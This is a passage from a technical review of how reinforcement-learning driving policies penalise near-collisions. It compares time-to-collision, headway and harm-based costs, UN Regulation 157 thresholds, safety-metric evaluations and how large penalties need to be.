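| 1/TTC | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| Probability × harm | 0 | 0.09 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.18 |

Some planners improve a plan by following the slope of the cost. The step cost can't guide them because it is flat on both sides of the threshold. The ramp has a slope of 0.044 per metre at both 20 m and 10 m, but is flat at 40 m. The slope of 1/TTC is 0.009 per metre at 40 m, 0.038 at 20 m and 0.15 at 10 m, so the planner gets a weak signal early that strengthens as the distance shrinks. Probability times harm is flat at 40 m, with a slope of 0.07 per metre at 20 m and 0.37 at 10 m.

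A reinforcement learner compares the total cost after different actions rather than following that slope directly, so it can still learn from a step cost as long as one of the actions keeps the car out of the penalized zone or gets it out sooner. Half a second of braking from 20 m doesn't change the step cost, but it cuts 1/TTC by about a third and the ramp by more than half. It cuts probability times harm by nearly 90%, because braking reduces both factors.

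When the stopped vehicle is 10 m away, the step cost can even favor the wrong action. The car will hit the vehicle either way, after 0.67 s if it holds its speed and after 0.87 s if it brakes fully. If the drive ends at contact, the braking car accumulates more cost because it spends longer in the zone where the step cost applies. Probability times harm, added up over time, comes to about 3.1 for holding speed and 2.8 for braking, so it correctly favors braking.

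Penalties that steepen near a collision need a limit to keep them from growing to infinity. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) penalizes two gaps, each with a term that grows as the gap shrinks, and adds a small constant to each gap before dividing by it. A collision has a separate penalty, for instance 3,000. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025), the penalty for a low TTC is at most 1, compared with 50 for a collision. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) uses an exponential curve and treats any value of 1 or more as a collision, so it does not distinguish a violating state from a very dangerous one.

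A reward function can also account for danger by scaling down the reward instead of subtracting a penalty. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies the reward for progress by several factors, one of which depends on TTC and stays between 0.1 and 1. A low TTC can then cut the reward for moving forward by up to 90%, but it can't make moving forward worse than standing still. This was evidently not enough on its own, since the paper also subtracts a penalty when TTC is nearly critical and gives a flat −5 to any 3.2-second stretch of driving that contains a collision.

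### Three recent safety costs

Three papers from 2026 use a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with a cost that starts before contact.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, train a policy to change lanes on a simulated highway. Their cost is a linear ramp on headway,

c = max(0, 1 − d/(1.2 v)),

where d is the distance to the other vehicle and v is the car's own speed. It starts at a headway of 1.2 s, or 18 m at 15 m/s. Collisions appear only in the reward.

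*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) trains several cars to merge onto a motorway together. Its cost is the sum of a charge for collisions and a charge of 1/TTC (the inverse of the time to collision) for each of the nearest vehicles ahead and behind, applied whenever the gap is closing. *BAP-SRL* trains a car to cross an intersection while a cyclist runs a red light, one vehicle tailgates the car at 1 m and another drives alongside. For each of these three road users, it assigns a cost of 50 for a collision and a separate cost of 5 × probability × harm at every step.

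The next table gives the near-collision part of each cost. It sets the weight on Teng and colleagues' front term to 1 and assumes equal masses for *BAP-SRL*. The costs use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Cost | 40 m | 20 m | 10 m | 2 m behind a car at equal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Teng and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 |
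| *BAP-SRL* | 0 | 0.46 | 11.6 | 0 |

The three designs rank these states differently. The headway cost is twice as high for tailgating as for a state from which a crash is certain, while the other two designs assign tailgating zero cost. Teng and colleagues partly compensate by adding a headway term to the reward, but that term does not count towards the cost limit, so enough reward for progress can outweigh it.

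Oddly, the paper's formula also sets a minimum cost for any closing gap, because it caps TTC before inverting it. If the cap were 10 s, a car gaining on another at 0.1 m/s from 100 m away would get a cost of 0.1, the same as a car 10 s from impact, but the cost would drop to zero if the two speeds matched exactly. The paper doesn't give the cap or the weights, so we can't calculate how many collisions its cost limit of 75 would allow.

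A more serious problem is that the harm factor in *BAP-SRL* is the change in speed that the automated car itself would undergo, which depends on the mass of whatever it hits. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary car of the same mass at 15 m/s, its speed changes by 7.5 m/s. If it instead hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, its speed changes by 0.85 m/s. Endangering the cyclist therefore costs about a ninth as much as endangering the other car, although the cyclist is far more likely to die. The method compensates by giving the constraints for vulnerable road users a higher priority during training. With all the priorities set equal, collisions with the cyclist rose from 2% of test runs to 9%.

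### Whether the cost itself made the difference

None of these three papers includes an *ablation* of its cost, which would be an experiment that removes or changes the cost and keeps the rest of the method. Huang and colleagues ablate the parts of their method that let an older "teacher" policy guide the new one. Teng and colleagues ablate the parts that assign credit and blame among the cars, and *BAP-SRL* ablates how it weights the constraints. All the learning methods that Teng and colleagues compare use the same cost, so a better cost can't explain the low crash rates of *CARGO*.

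Their results show that the crash rate depends heavily on how the learner uses the cost. In light traffic, they kept their cost function and changed only the method of enforcing the limit. The crash rate was 2% with their own method and 17% and 23% with two established ones.

The tables in all three papers also allow a rough check on whether a lower near-collision cost goes with fewer crashes. Often the link is loose:

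- In Huang and colleagues' light traffic, a policy copied from an earlier task and fine-tuned had an average cost of 0.68 and crashed in 2% of drives. A version of their method without its three main modules had a cost of 0.76 and crashed in 37%.
- In Teng and colleagues' dense traffic, two rival methods spent almost the same share of time below the TTC threshold, 5.1% and 5.3%. One crashed in 11% of drives and the other in 33%.
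- In *BAP-SRL*, average risk ranged only from 0.48 to 0.63 among the methods trained with constraints, while collision rates ranged from 9% to 46%.

The first mismatch may arise partly because a crash ends the drive, so a policy that crashes early has less time to build up cost. Cost also tracked crashes more closely when Huang and colleagues tested their policies among replayed vehicles recorded on a Californian highway, where the two measures ranked the policies in nearly the same order. Still, a policy that halves its near-collision cost has not necessarily halved its crashes, so anyone using such a cost needs to count crashes separately, as all three papers do.

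*BAP-SRL*, for example, limits each collision cost to 0.1 per drive. At 50 per collision, that allows one collision of each kind in 500 drives. The method was the safest in the comparison, but its trained policy still hit the cyclist in 2% of test drives, the vehicle behind in 3% and the vehicle alongside in 4%, which is ten to twenty times the limit.

### Costs learned from data

A designer can train a network to produce the cost instead of choosing a measure and a curve. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley et al., 2026) does this for a camera-based planner. In each situation, the planner generates 512 paths the car could physically follow over the next three seconds, and the network gives each a cost between 0 and 100.

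Nobody tells the network what the right cost is. Training only requires that each path cost more than the one the human driver took, by at least a certain margin:

cost of the path ≥ cost of the human's path + m.

The "safety margin" m is measured in units of cost, not distance on the road. It grows with the distance between the path and the human's path, and jumps if the path hits something or leaves the road.

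This paper does ablate the cost. The researchers trained the same planner with different margins and counted how often its chosen path would have hit something. They did this first on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, and then on 2.6 hours of driving in Germany that the planner had not trained on.

| What sets the margin | Collisions, nuScenes | Collisions, German drives |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human's path | 0.20% | 1.71% |
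| Hitting something or leaving the road | 0.11% | 1.48% |
| Both | 0.07% | 0.68% |

Imitating human drivers and avoiding crashes each helped, and combining them worked best. This is probably because human drivers keep their distance from hazards, so training a planner to stay near their paths penalizes closeness even without an explicit term for it.

The researchers also varied how the program decides during training whether a path leads to a collision. The collision rate on nuScenes was 0.10% when the program checked paths against what other road users actually did, and 0.07% when it checked them against several predicted futures. With several futures, the network learns to penalize paths that would have ended in a crash if someone had behaved differently, which is the purpose of a near-collision cost. But the nuScenes test drives contain only about 6,000 frames, less than an hour of driving,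 so the difference is roughly two frames, and the German results are stronger evidence.

Another limitation is that these tests are *open-loop*, meaning that the program compares a planned path with a recording. The car never drives the path, and nobody reacts to it. The learned cost also generalized poorly. It gave an unsafe path a higher cost than a safe one 86% of the time on nuScenes but only 63% of the time on the German drives. Guessing would give 50%.

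Other researchers have used more unusual data. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) trains a network to predict a signal in people's brain recordings and uses the prediction as a reward, although it keeps a hand-written reward for following distance and a penalty of 100 for a collision. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) takes its reward from a model trained on images and text. In one experiment, the researchers removed the collision penalty from DriveVLM-RL and from the methods they compared it with. DriveVLM-RL had the fewest of what the paper calls extreme collisions, while some of the other methods matched or beat it at completing routes. This is some evidence that penalizing danger can teach caution even without a collision penalty, though the experiment used only three training runs per method.

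### Rewards published by developers

Companies that build self-driving systems rarely publish the numbers their vehicles use, but some of their research papers contain a reward. The clearest charge for closeness is in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), from Waymo. Its collision term is

R = min(d − 1, 0),

where d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle. The reward is zero beyond 1 m and falls to −1 at contact. A similar term applies within 1 m of the road edge.

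For the car in the running example, this reward is zero at 40 m, 20 m and 10 m. At 15 m/s the car covers the last metre in 0.07 s, so the term gives hardly more warning of a head-on approach than a collision-only cost. It matters more when the car passes close to a parked vehicle. It also adds no extra penalty for contact, so the penalty is 0.9 for a gap of 10 cm and 1 for a collision. Such a mild reward can work because the policy learns mainly by imitating human drivers, who already keep sensible distances, and the reward only has to correct it.

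Apple's Gigaflow learns to drive without human examples, through *self-play*, in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles in a simulator. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a similar system, with reward terms that follow Gigaflow's. None of these terms penalises closeness to another vehicle. The penalty for hitting one at v metres per second is C(1 + 0.1v), so it rises from about C near zero speed to 2.5C at 15 m/s. C varies at random from vehicle to vehicle, so the simulator has both careful and reckless drivers.

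Gigaflow reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, including both collisions and departures from the road. Sisask and colleagues' better model trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving. In tests, it broke many more traffic rules than Gigaflow but collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) also penalises only contact and leaving the road, by 0.75 each, and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. *RAD* (2025) trains in reconstructions of real streets. It penalises collisions on contact, but it also penalises straying from a human driver's path, so it too may learn safe distances indirectly.

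Together with Li and colleagues' experiments, these systems are the best evidence against the need for a near-collision cost, at least where crashes do no harm. But the policies may learn to avoid crashes only with drivers like those they trained with. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies by self-play under two different rewards. One covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, while the other added terms such as comfort and lane position. With either reward, the policies rarely caused a crash among copies of themselves but did much worse among vehicles driven by a standard car-following model. A gap that is safe when the other driver is a copy of the policy may be too small for other drivers, and a reward that counts only crashes gives the policy no reason to leave a larger one.

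## Choosing the threshold and testing whether it predicts collisions

A designer who wants to penalize closeness has to choose the threshold at which the penalty starts. Published cost functions use a headway of 1.2 s, a time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 s or a distance of 1 m. A designer can calculate the threshold from how hard the car can brake, base it on how people drive, take it from a regulation, or try several values in simulation and keep the best. These methods give very different answers, and even a threshold from a well-established source may predict crashes poorly.

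### Why one time to collision does not suit every speed

To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car must decelerate at v/(2 × TTC), where v is its speed. A threshold of 1.5 s therefore means gentle braking of 1.7 m/s² at 5 m/s, firm braking of 5 m/s² at 15 m/s, and 10 m/s² at 30 m/s. A car that can brake at no more than 8 m/s² can stop in time from this threshold only at speeds up to 24 m/s (86 km/h). At higher motorway speeds, the cost would still be zero when the car could no longer stop, while in a car park it would penalise an ordinary approach to a barrier.

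Braking physics suggests a threshold that rises with speed:

TTC threshold = δ + v/(2a).

Here δ is the delay before the brakes act and a is the hardest braking the designer will accept. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 5 m/s², the threshold is 1 s at 5 m/s, 2 s at 15 m/s and 3.5 s at 30 m/s. If the vehicle ahead is moving at a steady speed, v is the closing speed.

The designer still has to choose a, which must stay below the deceleration the tyres can deliver, with some margin for measurement error. If a sensor reads a closing speed of 15 m/s as 14 m/s, a cost that should start at a required deceleration of 5 m/s² starts at a gap of 19.6 m instead of 22.5 m.

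### Thresholds taken from human driving

Another option is to look at when people brake, on the theory that drivers react to danger. But drivers also brake for comfort and out of habit, and a driver looking at a phone does not brake at all. In *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier comparison of five collision-warning measures that included braking harder than 0.23 g (about 2.3 m/s²) in its definition of a dangerous moment. They object that such rules depend on the judgement of whoever writes them.

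For the car approaching a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s, a threshold of 2.3 m/s² corresponds to a gap of 50 m. The safety cost would start to apply while the car still had more than three times the room it needs to stop. Drivers may start to slow down at about that point, but it seems too early to penalize the car for being in danger.

### The line in UN Regulation 157

The most explicit legal thresholds are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive the car at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, which has been in force since January 2021.

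The regulation defines an "imminent collision risk" as one that a braking demand below 5 m/s² cannot avert. The system must then perform an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary, until the risk has gone or the driver switches the system off. For a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s, the threshold distance is 22.5 m, so the 20 m state in the running example counts as an imminent collision risk and the 40 m state does not.

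Despite the name, the definition marks the start of emergency driving, well before a collision becomes unavoidable. A car that starts braking at 8 m/s² when it is 22.5 m away stops with 8 m to spare.

On a slippery road, the car can cross the deceleration threshold after braking can no longer prevent a collision. On packed snow, the car needs about 38 m to stop. Read literally, the legal definition applies once the car is closer than that, because no braking demand below 5 m/s² would prevent the collision. But a program that calculates the required deceleration and compares it with 5 m/s² would not react until 22.5 m, about 16 m too late to stop.

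The same regulation uses several other decelerations, each for a different purpose.

| Deceleration | What it limits or defines |
|---|---|
| 3.0 m/s² | The braking that a regular lane change may force on a vehicle coming up behind |
| 4.0 m/s² | The braking the system should aim not to exceed when it stops because the driver has not taken over |
| 5.0 m/s² | The start of an emergency manoeuvre |
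| 6.0 m/s² | The braking assumed when deciding which cut-ins the system must survive |

An older European rule for emergency braking systems, published on EUR-Lex, starts the emergency phase at a braking demand of 4 m/s². A designer who uses a regulatory threshold therefore has to specify which one. The costs discussed so far neglect the 3.0 m/s² limit the most, because they mostly score the danger to the automated car and ignore the braking it forces on others.

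Required deceleration is zero when two cars travel close together at the same speed, so the United Nations regulation also sets a minimum headway. For cars, this rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h, and national rules apply above that. At 15 m/s, the minimum is 1.54 s, or 23 m. If another vehicle cuts in and shortens the gap, the system must restore the distance when it can, without braking harshly unless there is an emergency. A plain headway cost has no such allowance, so it penalizes the car for a gap that another driver has just shortened. The car can end the penalty fastest by braking hard, even if another vehicle is following it.

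### Which collisions count as preventable

For cut-ins, the regulation requires the system to avoid a collision if the TTC is greater than

closing speed/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

This is the braking formula above with a delay of 0.35 s and braking of 6 m/s². Timing starts when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The duty applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the limit is 1.6 s, or 24 m.

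In other situations, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The regulation offers two simulated drivers as guidance on which collisions such a person could prevent. One takes 0.4 s to perceive a risk, then a further 0.75 s to start braking. For this simulated driver, a cut-in counts as dangerous only if the TTC is below 2 s.

The other simulated driver uses what the regulation calls fuzzy safety metrics, which rate danger from 0 to 1. *Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metrics for real-time assessment of rear-end collision risk* (2020) presents the two scores and compares them with older measures on empirical observations. Each score is 0 when the gap is longer than the distance sufficient for comfortable braking at 4 m/s², and 1 when it is below a shorter distance that requires braking at 6 m/s². The score changes linearly in between. Both scores allow 0.75 s to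 react.

The proactive score assumes the vehicle ahead may brake at 7 m/s² and adds a margin for the gap at standstill, while the critical score assumes that vehicle will hold its speed. If only the proactive score is above zero, the simulated driver brakes at 4 m/s² times that score. When the critical score is above zero, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² plus 2 m/s² times the critical score. The table applies these formulas to a car travelling at a constant 15 m/s.

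| Situation | Proactive score | Critical score | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m from a stopped vehicle | 0 | 0 | None |
| 40 m from a stopped vehicle | 0.30 | 0 | 1.2 m/s² |
| 35 m from a stopped vehicle | 0.74 | 0.47 | 4.9 m/s² |
| 20 m from a stopped vehicle | 1 | 1 | 6.0 m/s² |
| 5 m behind a car at equal speed | 1 | 0 | 4.0 m/s² |

The scores rise for tailgating as well as for a fast approach, and they grow smoothly, so they would make a more useful cost than most single measures. But they were designed for a different purpose, and reusing them as a cost carries a risk. A car that follows at the regulation's own minimum distance of 23 m gets a proactive score of 0.37, so the cost would continuously penalize a gap the law allows.

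If the simulated driver's braking fails to prevent a collision, the regulation's guidance classes the scenario as unpreventable. Even at 6 m/s² from the start, this driver needs about 33.5 m to stop from 15 m/s, including the reaction time and almost half a second for the braking to build up. The car in the running example needs 14.1 m. If a lorry ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle 25 m away, the car can easily avoid a collision classed as unpreventable under the legal model. According to the regulation, automated systems may prevent some collisions that its human model cannot. The "unpreventable" category is useful for deciding whom to blame, but it would be a serious mistake to design a planner that stops trying to avoid collisions in that category.

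Vass, Mattas and colleagues tested the fuzzy model on a series of cut-ins and found that it could sort preventable cases by difficulty. This result supports using the model to choose test scenarios, but it does not show how often a given score precedes a crash in ordinary traffic.

The next table compares the gaps at which these thresholds take effect. All assume a stationary vehicle ahead except the cut-in rule, which uses the same closing speed.

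| Threshold | 5 m/s | 15 m/s | 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last chance to stop at 8 m/s², no delay | 1.6 m | 14.1 m | 56 m |
| TTC of 1.5 s | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 45 m |
| Imminent collision risk | 2.5 m | 22.5 m | 90 m |
| Cut-in rule | 3.8 m | 24 m | 86 m |
| Fuzzy driver model starts to brake | 10.9 m | 43 m | 139 m |

At 15 m/s, the fixed TTC and the two legal rules give nearly the same distance, so a designer who tested only at that speed would see little reason to prefer one. At 30 m/s, the legal distances are about twice the fixed-TTC distance, which is the only one in the table shorter than the stopping distance.

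### Newer rules leave more to the manufacturer

In June 2026, the UN adopted Regulation 185. UNECE (2026), the UN's economic commission for Europe, lists it as covering automated driving in passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor performance on the road.

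In the meeting records in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), officials explained that the new rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests. The May 2026 draft guidance described there includes threshold definitions for "critical occurrences" in its templates for reporting on vehicles in service. A reporting threshold has a different purpose from a safety cost, since it has to be easy to apply consistently after the event. It could still help designers a great deal, because if manufacturers count near-collisions in the same way, researchers can check whether fleets with more of them also have more crashes.

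### Testing measures against moments of no escape

To test whether a threshold gives useful warning, researchers need an independent way to decide when a car was in danger. Yan and colleagues did this after the drive, when every other vehicle's path was known, by having a program work backward from a crash and check at each moment whether the car could still have avoided a collision.

The program searches for a sequence of braking, accelerating and steering that keeps the car clear of the other cars' recorded paths for the next two seconds. If there is none, the collision is unavoidable from that moment. A good measure should trigger an alarm by then, preferably earlier. In a drive without a crash, any alarm counts as false.

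They applied this test to 5,050 simulated drives of 400 m each on a straight three-lane motorway, 50 of which ended in a crash. The other vehicles followed a model built from recorded human driving. For the crash drives, the simulator made these vehicles behave more dangerously because crashes would otherwise have taken too long to collect.

The researchers compared three measures:

- **TTC** considers only a vehicle ahead in the car's own lane.
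- **The PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM)** assumes that the others hold their speed and heading, plans an escape for the car, and measures how hard the car would have to brake or steer.
- **The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM)** assumes that one other vehicle does its worst while the car responds as well as it can, and measures the time until they collide.

Each measure can miss a dangerous moment or raise a false alarm. *Recall* is the share of dangerous moments that set off the alarm, and *precision* is the share of alarms that are justified. A stricter threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Yan and colleagues therefore varied the thresholds from 0.1 to 4 s for the two time-based measures and from 0.8 to 8 m/s² for PCM, and compared the resulting curves.

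MPrISM had the highest recall, but generally lower precision than the others. PCM always had higher recall than TTC at similar precision. Requiring a warning 0.5 s or 1 s before the point of no escape made all three measures worse overall at separating danger from safety, but their ranking stayed much the same.

The ranking is easier to understand from individual cases than from the curves. The table shows four simulated drives and one real crash, with thresholds of 1 s for TTC and MPrISM and 8 m/s² for PCM.

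| Situation | Outcome | TTC | PCM | MPrISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car overtakes a vehicle in the next lane | No crash | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| A vehicle moves into the lane next to the car's | No crash | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| A vehicle cuts in sharply | Crash | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The car and another vehicle move into the same lane | Crash | Missed | Missed | Missed |
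| A vehicle enters a roundabout without yielding | Crash | Missed | Caught | Caught |

TTC missed the cut-in because the other vehicle was not yet in the car's lane. A longer threshold would not have helped, since there was no TTC value to compare with it. Changing the threshold affects how many false alarms and misses a measure produces, but it cannot make the measure respond to something left out of its calculation.

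MPrISM raised false alarms because it predicted that the neighbouring vehicle would swerve into the car, which few drivers do. It missed the crash in which both vehicles changed lanes because it represents each vehicle as a single circle. In its prediction, the corners of the two cars had already met, but the circles had not.

Roadside cameras recorded the roundabout crash in Ann Arbor, Michigan. MPrISM gave the alarm 0.7 s before the collision became unavoidable, and PCM gave it 0.5 s before. An automated system with fast brakes could use that time, but the human driver in the UN model could not, because that driver takes 0.75 s to react.

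The test had three limitations. The search for an escape did not require the car to stay on the road, so some moments that counted as avoidable may have been avoidable only by driving off it. The other vehicles kept to their recorded paths whatever the car did, although real drivers might have braked or swerved. Because the simulator produced its crashes by making other drivers aggressive, the crash drives may have favored a measure based on the assumption that other drivers are aggressive.

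The paper also reports tuning MPrISM in simulation, with three values for the distance at which two vehicles count as colliding. The largest, 4 m, caught the most dangers but also raised the most false alarms. Among the time thresholds, 0.8 s appeared to give the best balance between the two. Tuning is attractive because a designer can easily repeat it for any measure. But the 0.8 s value was fitted to fifty crashes on one straight road, and there is no reason to expect it to be right for a junction or for traffic at other speeds.

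### Missed dangers and false alarms

Precision depends heavily on how common crashes are. Suppose a measure catches 90% of the drives that are heading for a crash and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a dataset like Yan and colleagues', with 50 crashes and 5,000 safe drives, it would give 45 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be correct.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo had one crash per 780,000 miles on real roads. At that rate, only one 400 m stretch in about 3 million contains a crash, and the same measure would raise roughly 35,000 false alarms for each correct one. A test set with many crashes can therefore make a measure look far more precise than it would be in use.

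Some of those false alarms would be near misses, in which the car or someone else reacted just in time. Yan and colleagues count these as errors because they found no objective way to define a near miss. That standard is harsh but workable for an alarm, though it would be wrong for a safety cost, which is meant to discourage near misses too.

When the measure is a collision probability, the designer can derive the threshold from the harm each error does. Let M be the harm of ignoring a real collision and F the harm of an unnecessary emergency stop. Reacting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, so the threshold is

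p = F/(F + M).

Wang and colleagues' 5% alarm threshold is right if a missed collision is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems low for a motorway crash. If a missed collision is a thousand times as bad, the threshold should be about 0.1%.

Forecasts are rarely good enough to distinguish 0.1% from zero. In the safe cut-in described earlier, the forecasts for the same moment ranged from 3% to over 40%, so a 0.1% threshold would have raised a false alarm with every method. Wang and colleagues first check the stored unsafe set, which removes false alarms caused by a poor forecast in a safe situation but does not help in situations that are dangerous only if the other driver behaves very oddly.

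Yan and colleagues recommend different measures for different purposes. They suggest MPrISM for a safety guard inside the car, which needs high recall, while PCM may suit road tests of a vehicle's safety, where precision matters more. A safety cost needs fairly high recall and precision, because a missed danger gives the learner no warning and a false alarm permanently penalizes a harmless way of driving. If MPrISM were the cost, the policy would be penalized for overtaking even when nothing went wrong, and might learn to stay behind slow lorries.

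### From near-crashes to crash rates

Near-crashes are far more common than crashes, so researchers want to use them to estimate how often a driver or system will crash. This works only if near-crashes and crashes are related in a stable way.

The 100-Car study in Virginia recorded volunteers' everyday driving for about a year in cars fitted with cameras and sensors. It counted 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, in which someone had to brake or steer sharply to avoid a crash. That is about 11 near-crashes per crash, but the ratio varied by type of event. It was 25 to 1 for conflicts with a vehicle ahead (380 near-crashes and 15 crashes) and 2 to 1 for events involving only one vehicle, such as running off the road (48 near-crashes and 24 crashes).

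A single conversion factor would therefore be badly wrong for a system whose mix of conflicts differs from human drivers'. The figures also suggest that a cost based on the gap to the vehicle ahead targets the most common kind of near-crash but not the most common kind of crash. Many of the crashes were minor, though, and the two ratios are imprecise because they are based on only 15 and 24 crashes.

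Databases of near-misses can also help choose test scenarios. *Predicting the Severity of Driving Scenario for Rear-End and Cut-In Collisions* uses near-miss videos to build an indicator of potential risk for simulated tests.

*Extreme value methods* estimate the crash rate from how close near-misses come to being collisions. At a junction, for example, researchers might measure post-encroachment time, which falls to zero in a collision. They keep only encounters below a threshold, say 1.5 s, and fit a curve to how quickly the number of encounters falls as this time shrinks. They then extend the curve to zero, where there may be no observations.

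The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution. If y is how far an encounter falls below the threshold, the probability of falling at least that far is

P = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how spread out the close encounters are, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the more extreme ones become rare. A collision corresponds to y = 1.5 s. The table uses invented but plausible values, with σ = 0.3 s and 10,000 encounters a year below the threshold.

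| Shape ξ | Chance that a close encounter is a collision | Collisions per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | 67 |
| −0.10 | 0.098% | 10 |
| −0.15 | 0.0097% | 1 |
| −0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Small changes in the shape shift the estimate for a junction from dangerous to perfectly safe. The estimate can be useful for comparing sites or software versions measured in the same way, but a crash rate from this method deserves little trust without a wide margin of error.

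A threshold that is too loose fills the data with routine encounters that reveal little about extreme ones, while one that is too strict leaves too few encounters to estimate the shape of the distribution reliably. Analysts usually try a range of thresholds and look for one around which the fitted shape stays steady. This is a sound statistical reason for choosing a value, but it doesn't take into account whether the car can still brake in time.

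The method also assumes that crashes are near-misses that went slightly further. This is plausible when two attentive drivers misjudge a gap, but less plausible when a driver never looked or an automated system failed to detect a pedestrian, because ordinary near-misses don't reflect that kind of failure.

If the assumption holds, the same fit indicates how steeply the cost should rise as encounters get closer. With a shape parameter of −0.10, about 0.1% of encounters below 1.5 s end in collision, compared with 0.6% of those below 1 s and 5.6% of those below 0.5 s. A cost that rises linearly from 1.5 s to zero would greatly understate how much worse the closest encounters are.

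Some newer measures don't use a fixed threshold. Instead, a network learns from ordinary driving how much space people leave for a given speed, road surface and manoeuvre, then scores each moment by how unusually close the vehicles are. Training requires no recorded crashes. But unusual closeness is only a proxy for danger, and if the recorded drivers habitually tailgated, the network will treat tailgating as normal.

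### Why a good predictor can be a poor target

A measure that passes all these tests and reliably gives higher scores to more dangerous moments may still be a poor thing to minimise, because the total cost of a drive depends on the size of the scores, while recall and precision depend only on their order. If a designer squares the measure or takes its logarithm, and adjusts the threshold to match, the alarms stay exactly the same but the total cost changes.

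Two cost functions can rank every individual moment identically and still lead the planner to choose different manoeuvres. For example, one manoeuvre spends 1 s at a TTC of 0.5 s, and another spends 3 s at a TTC of 1 s. If the cost per second is 1/TTC, the totals are 2 and 3, so the planner picks the first manoeuvre, even though it comes closer to a collision. If the cost per second is 1/TTC², the totals are 4 and 3, so it picks the second. Because both costs rank moments identically, testing them as alarms could not show which is better.

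Another problem is that the evidence comes from drives in which nobody was optimising the measure, so its relation to crashes may not hold for a car trained to do so. Among human drivers, a low TTC may predict crashes partly because it is a sign of inattention. An automated car that brakes late but monitors the road constantly could have the same TTC with much less risk. A policy trained to keep TTC high can also do so without being any safer, for example by staying just behind another car at the same speed.

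During training, the car also encounters situations that the test data hardly covered. In the simulated motorway drives, TTC did not account for vehicles in other lanes or approaching from behind. This mattered less for a policy that already avoided those vehicles for other reasons, but a policy with TTC as its only safety cost would have no incentive to avoid them.

A designer can check for this with the hindsight test by training a policy on the cost, logging its drives, and looking for moments when it could no longer avoid a collision, including those where the cost was zero. If the cost was zero in a larger share of these moments than before training, the policy has moved its risk to where the measure cannot detect it, and changing the threshold will not make it detectable.

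## How large the cost has to be

Besides the threshold at which a cost starts, the designer has to choose how large the cost is. A learner that weighs the cost against reward will accept collisions in exchange for faster progress if the cost is too small, and may take far longer to learn or not drive at all if it is too large. Published analyses put the smallest safe penalty anywhere from a fraction of one step's reward to more than a billion times the reward for a whole drive, mostly because their assumptions about chance differ.

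### A penalty that works when nothing is random

Thomas and colleagues derived a penalty for a learner that pays only for violations. They subtract the penalty from the reward, so the learner maximises a single total, and they make three assumptions:

- The present state and action fully determine the next state.
- After a violation, the system stays in the violating state forever and pays C at every step.
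- Once an action has made a violation unavoidable, the violation follows within H steps of that action, whatever the system does next.

Suppose the ordinary reward for a step lies between r_min and r_max. The best an unsafe action can do is to earn r_max for H steps and then pay C forever. With a discount factor of γ, that total is

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ).

A safe action always leaves another safe action available, so the system never has to pay C. Even if it earns only r_min at every step, its total is r_min/(1 − γ). The worst safe action therefore beats the best unsafe one when

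C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The values of C in the table look small because the learner incurs C at every step from the crash onward. The last column converts this to a single cost at the moment of the crash, C/(1 − γ). The two car rows use the γ of 0.975 and the quarter-second steps from Li and colleagues' driving experiments. A car at 15 m/s that can no longer stop in time will hit the obstacle within 1.9 s, or eight steps, even with full braking.

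| Case | Reward per step | γ | H | C must exceed | As a single payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay before the crash | 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| Long delay before the crash | 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| Car at 15 m/s | 0 to 1 | 0.975 | 8 | 0.22 | 9 |
| Car at 15 m/s, with charges for delay | −1 to 1 | 0.975 | 8 | 1.45 | 58 |

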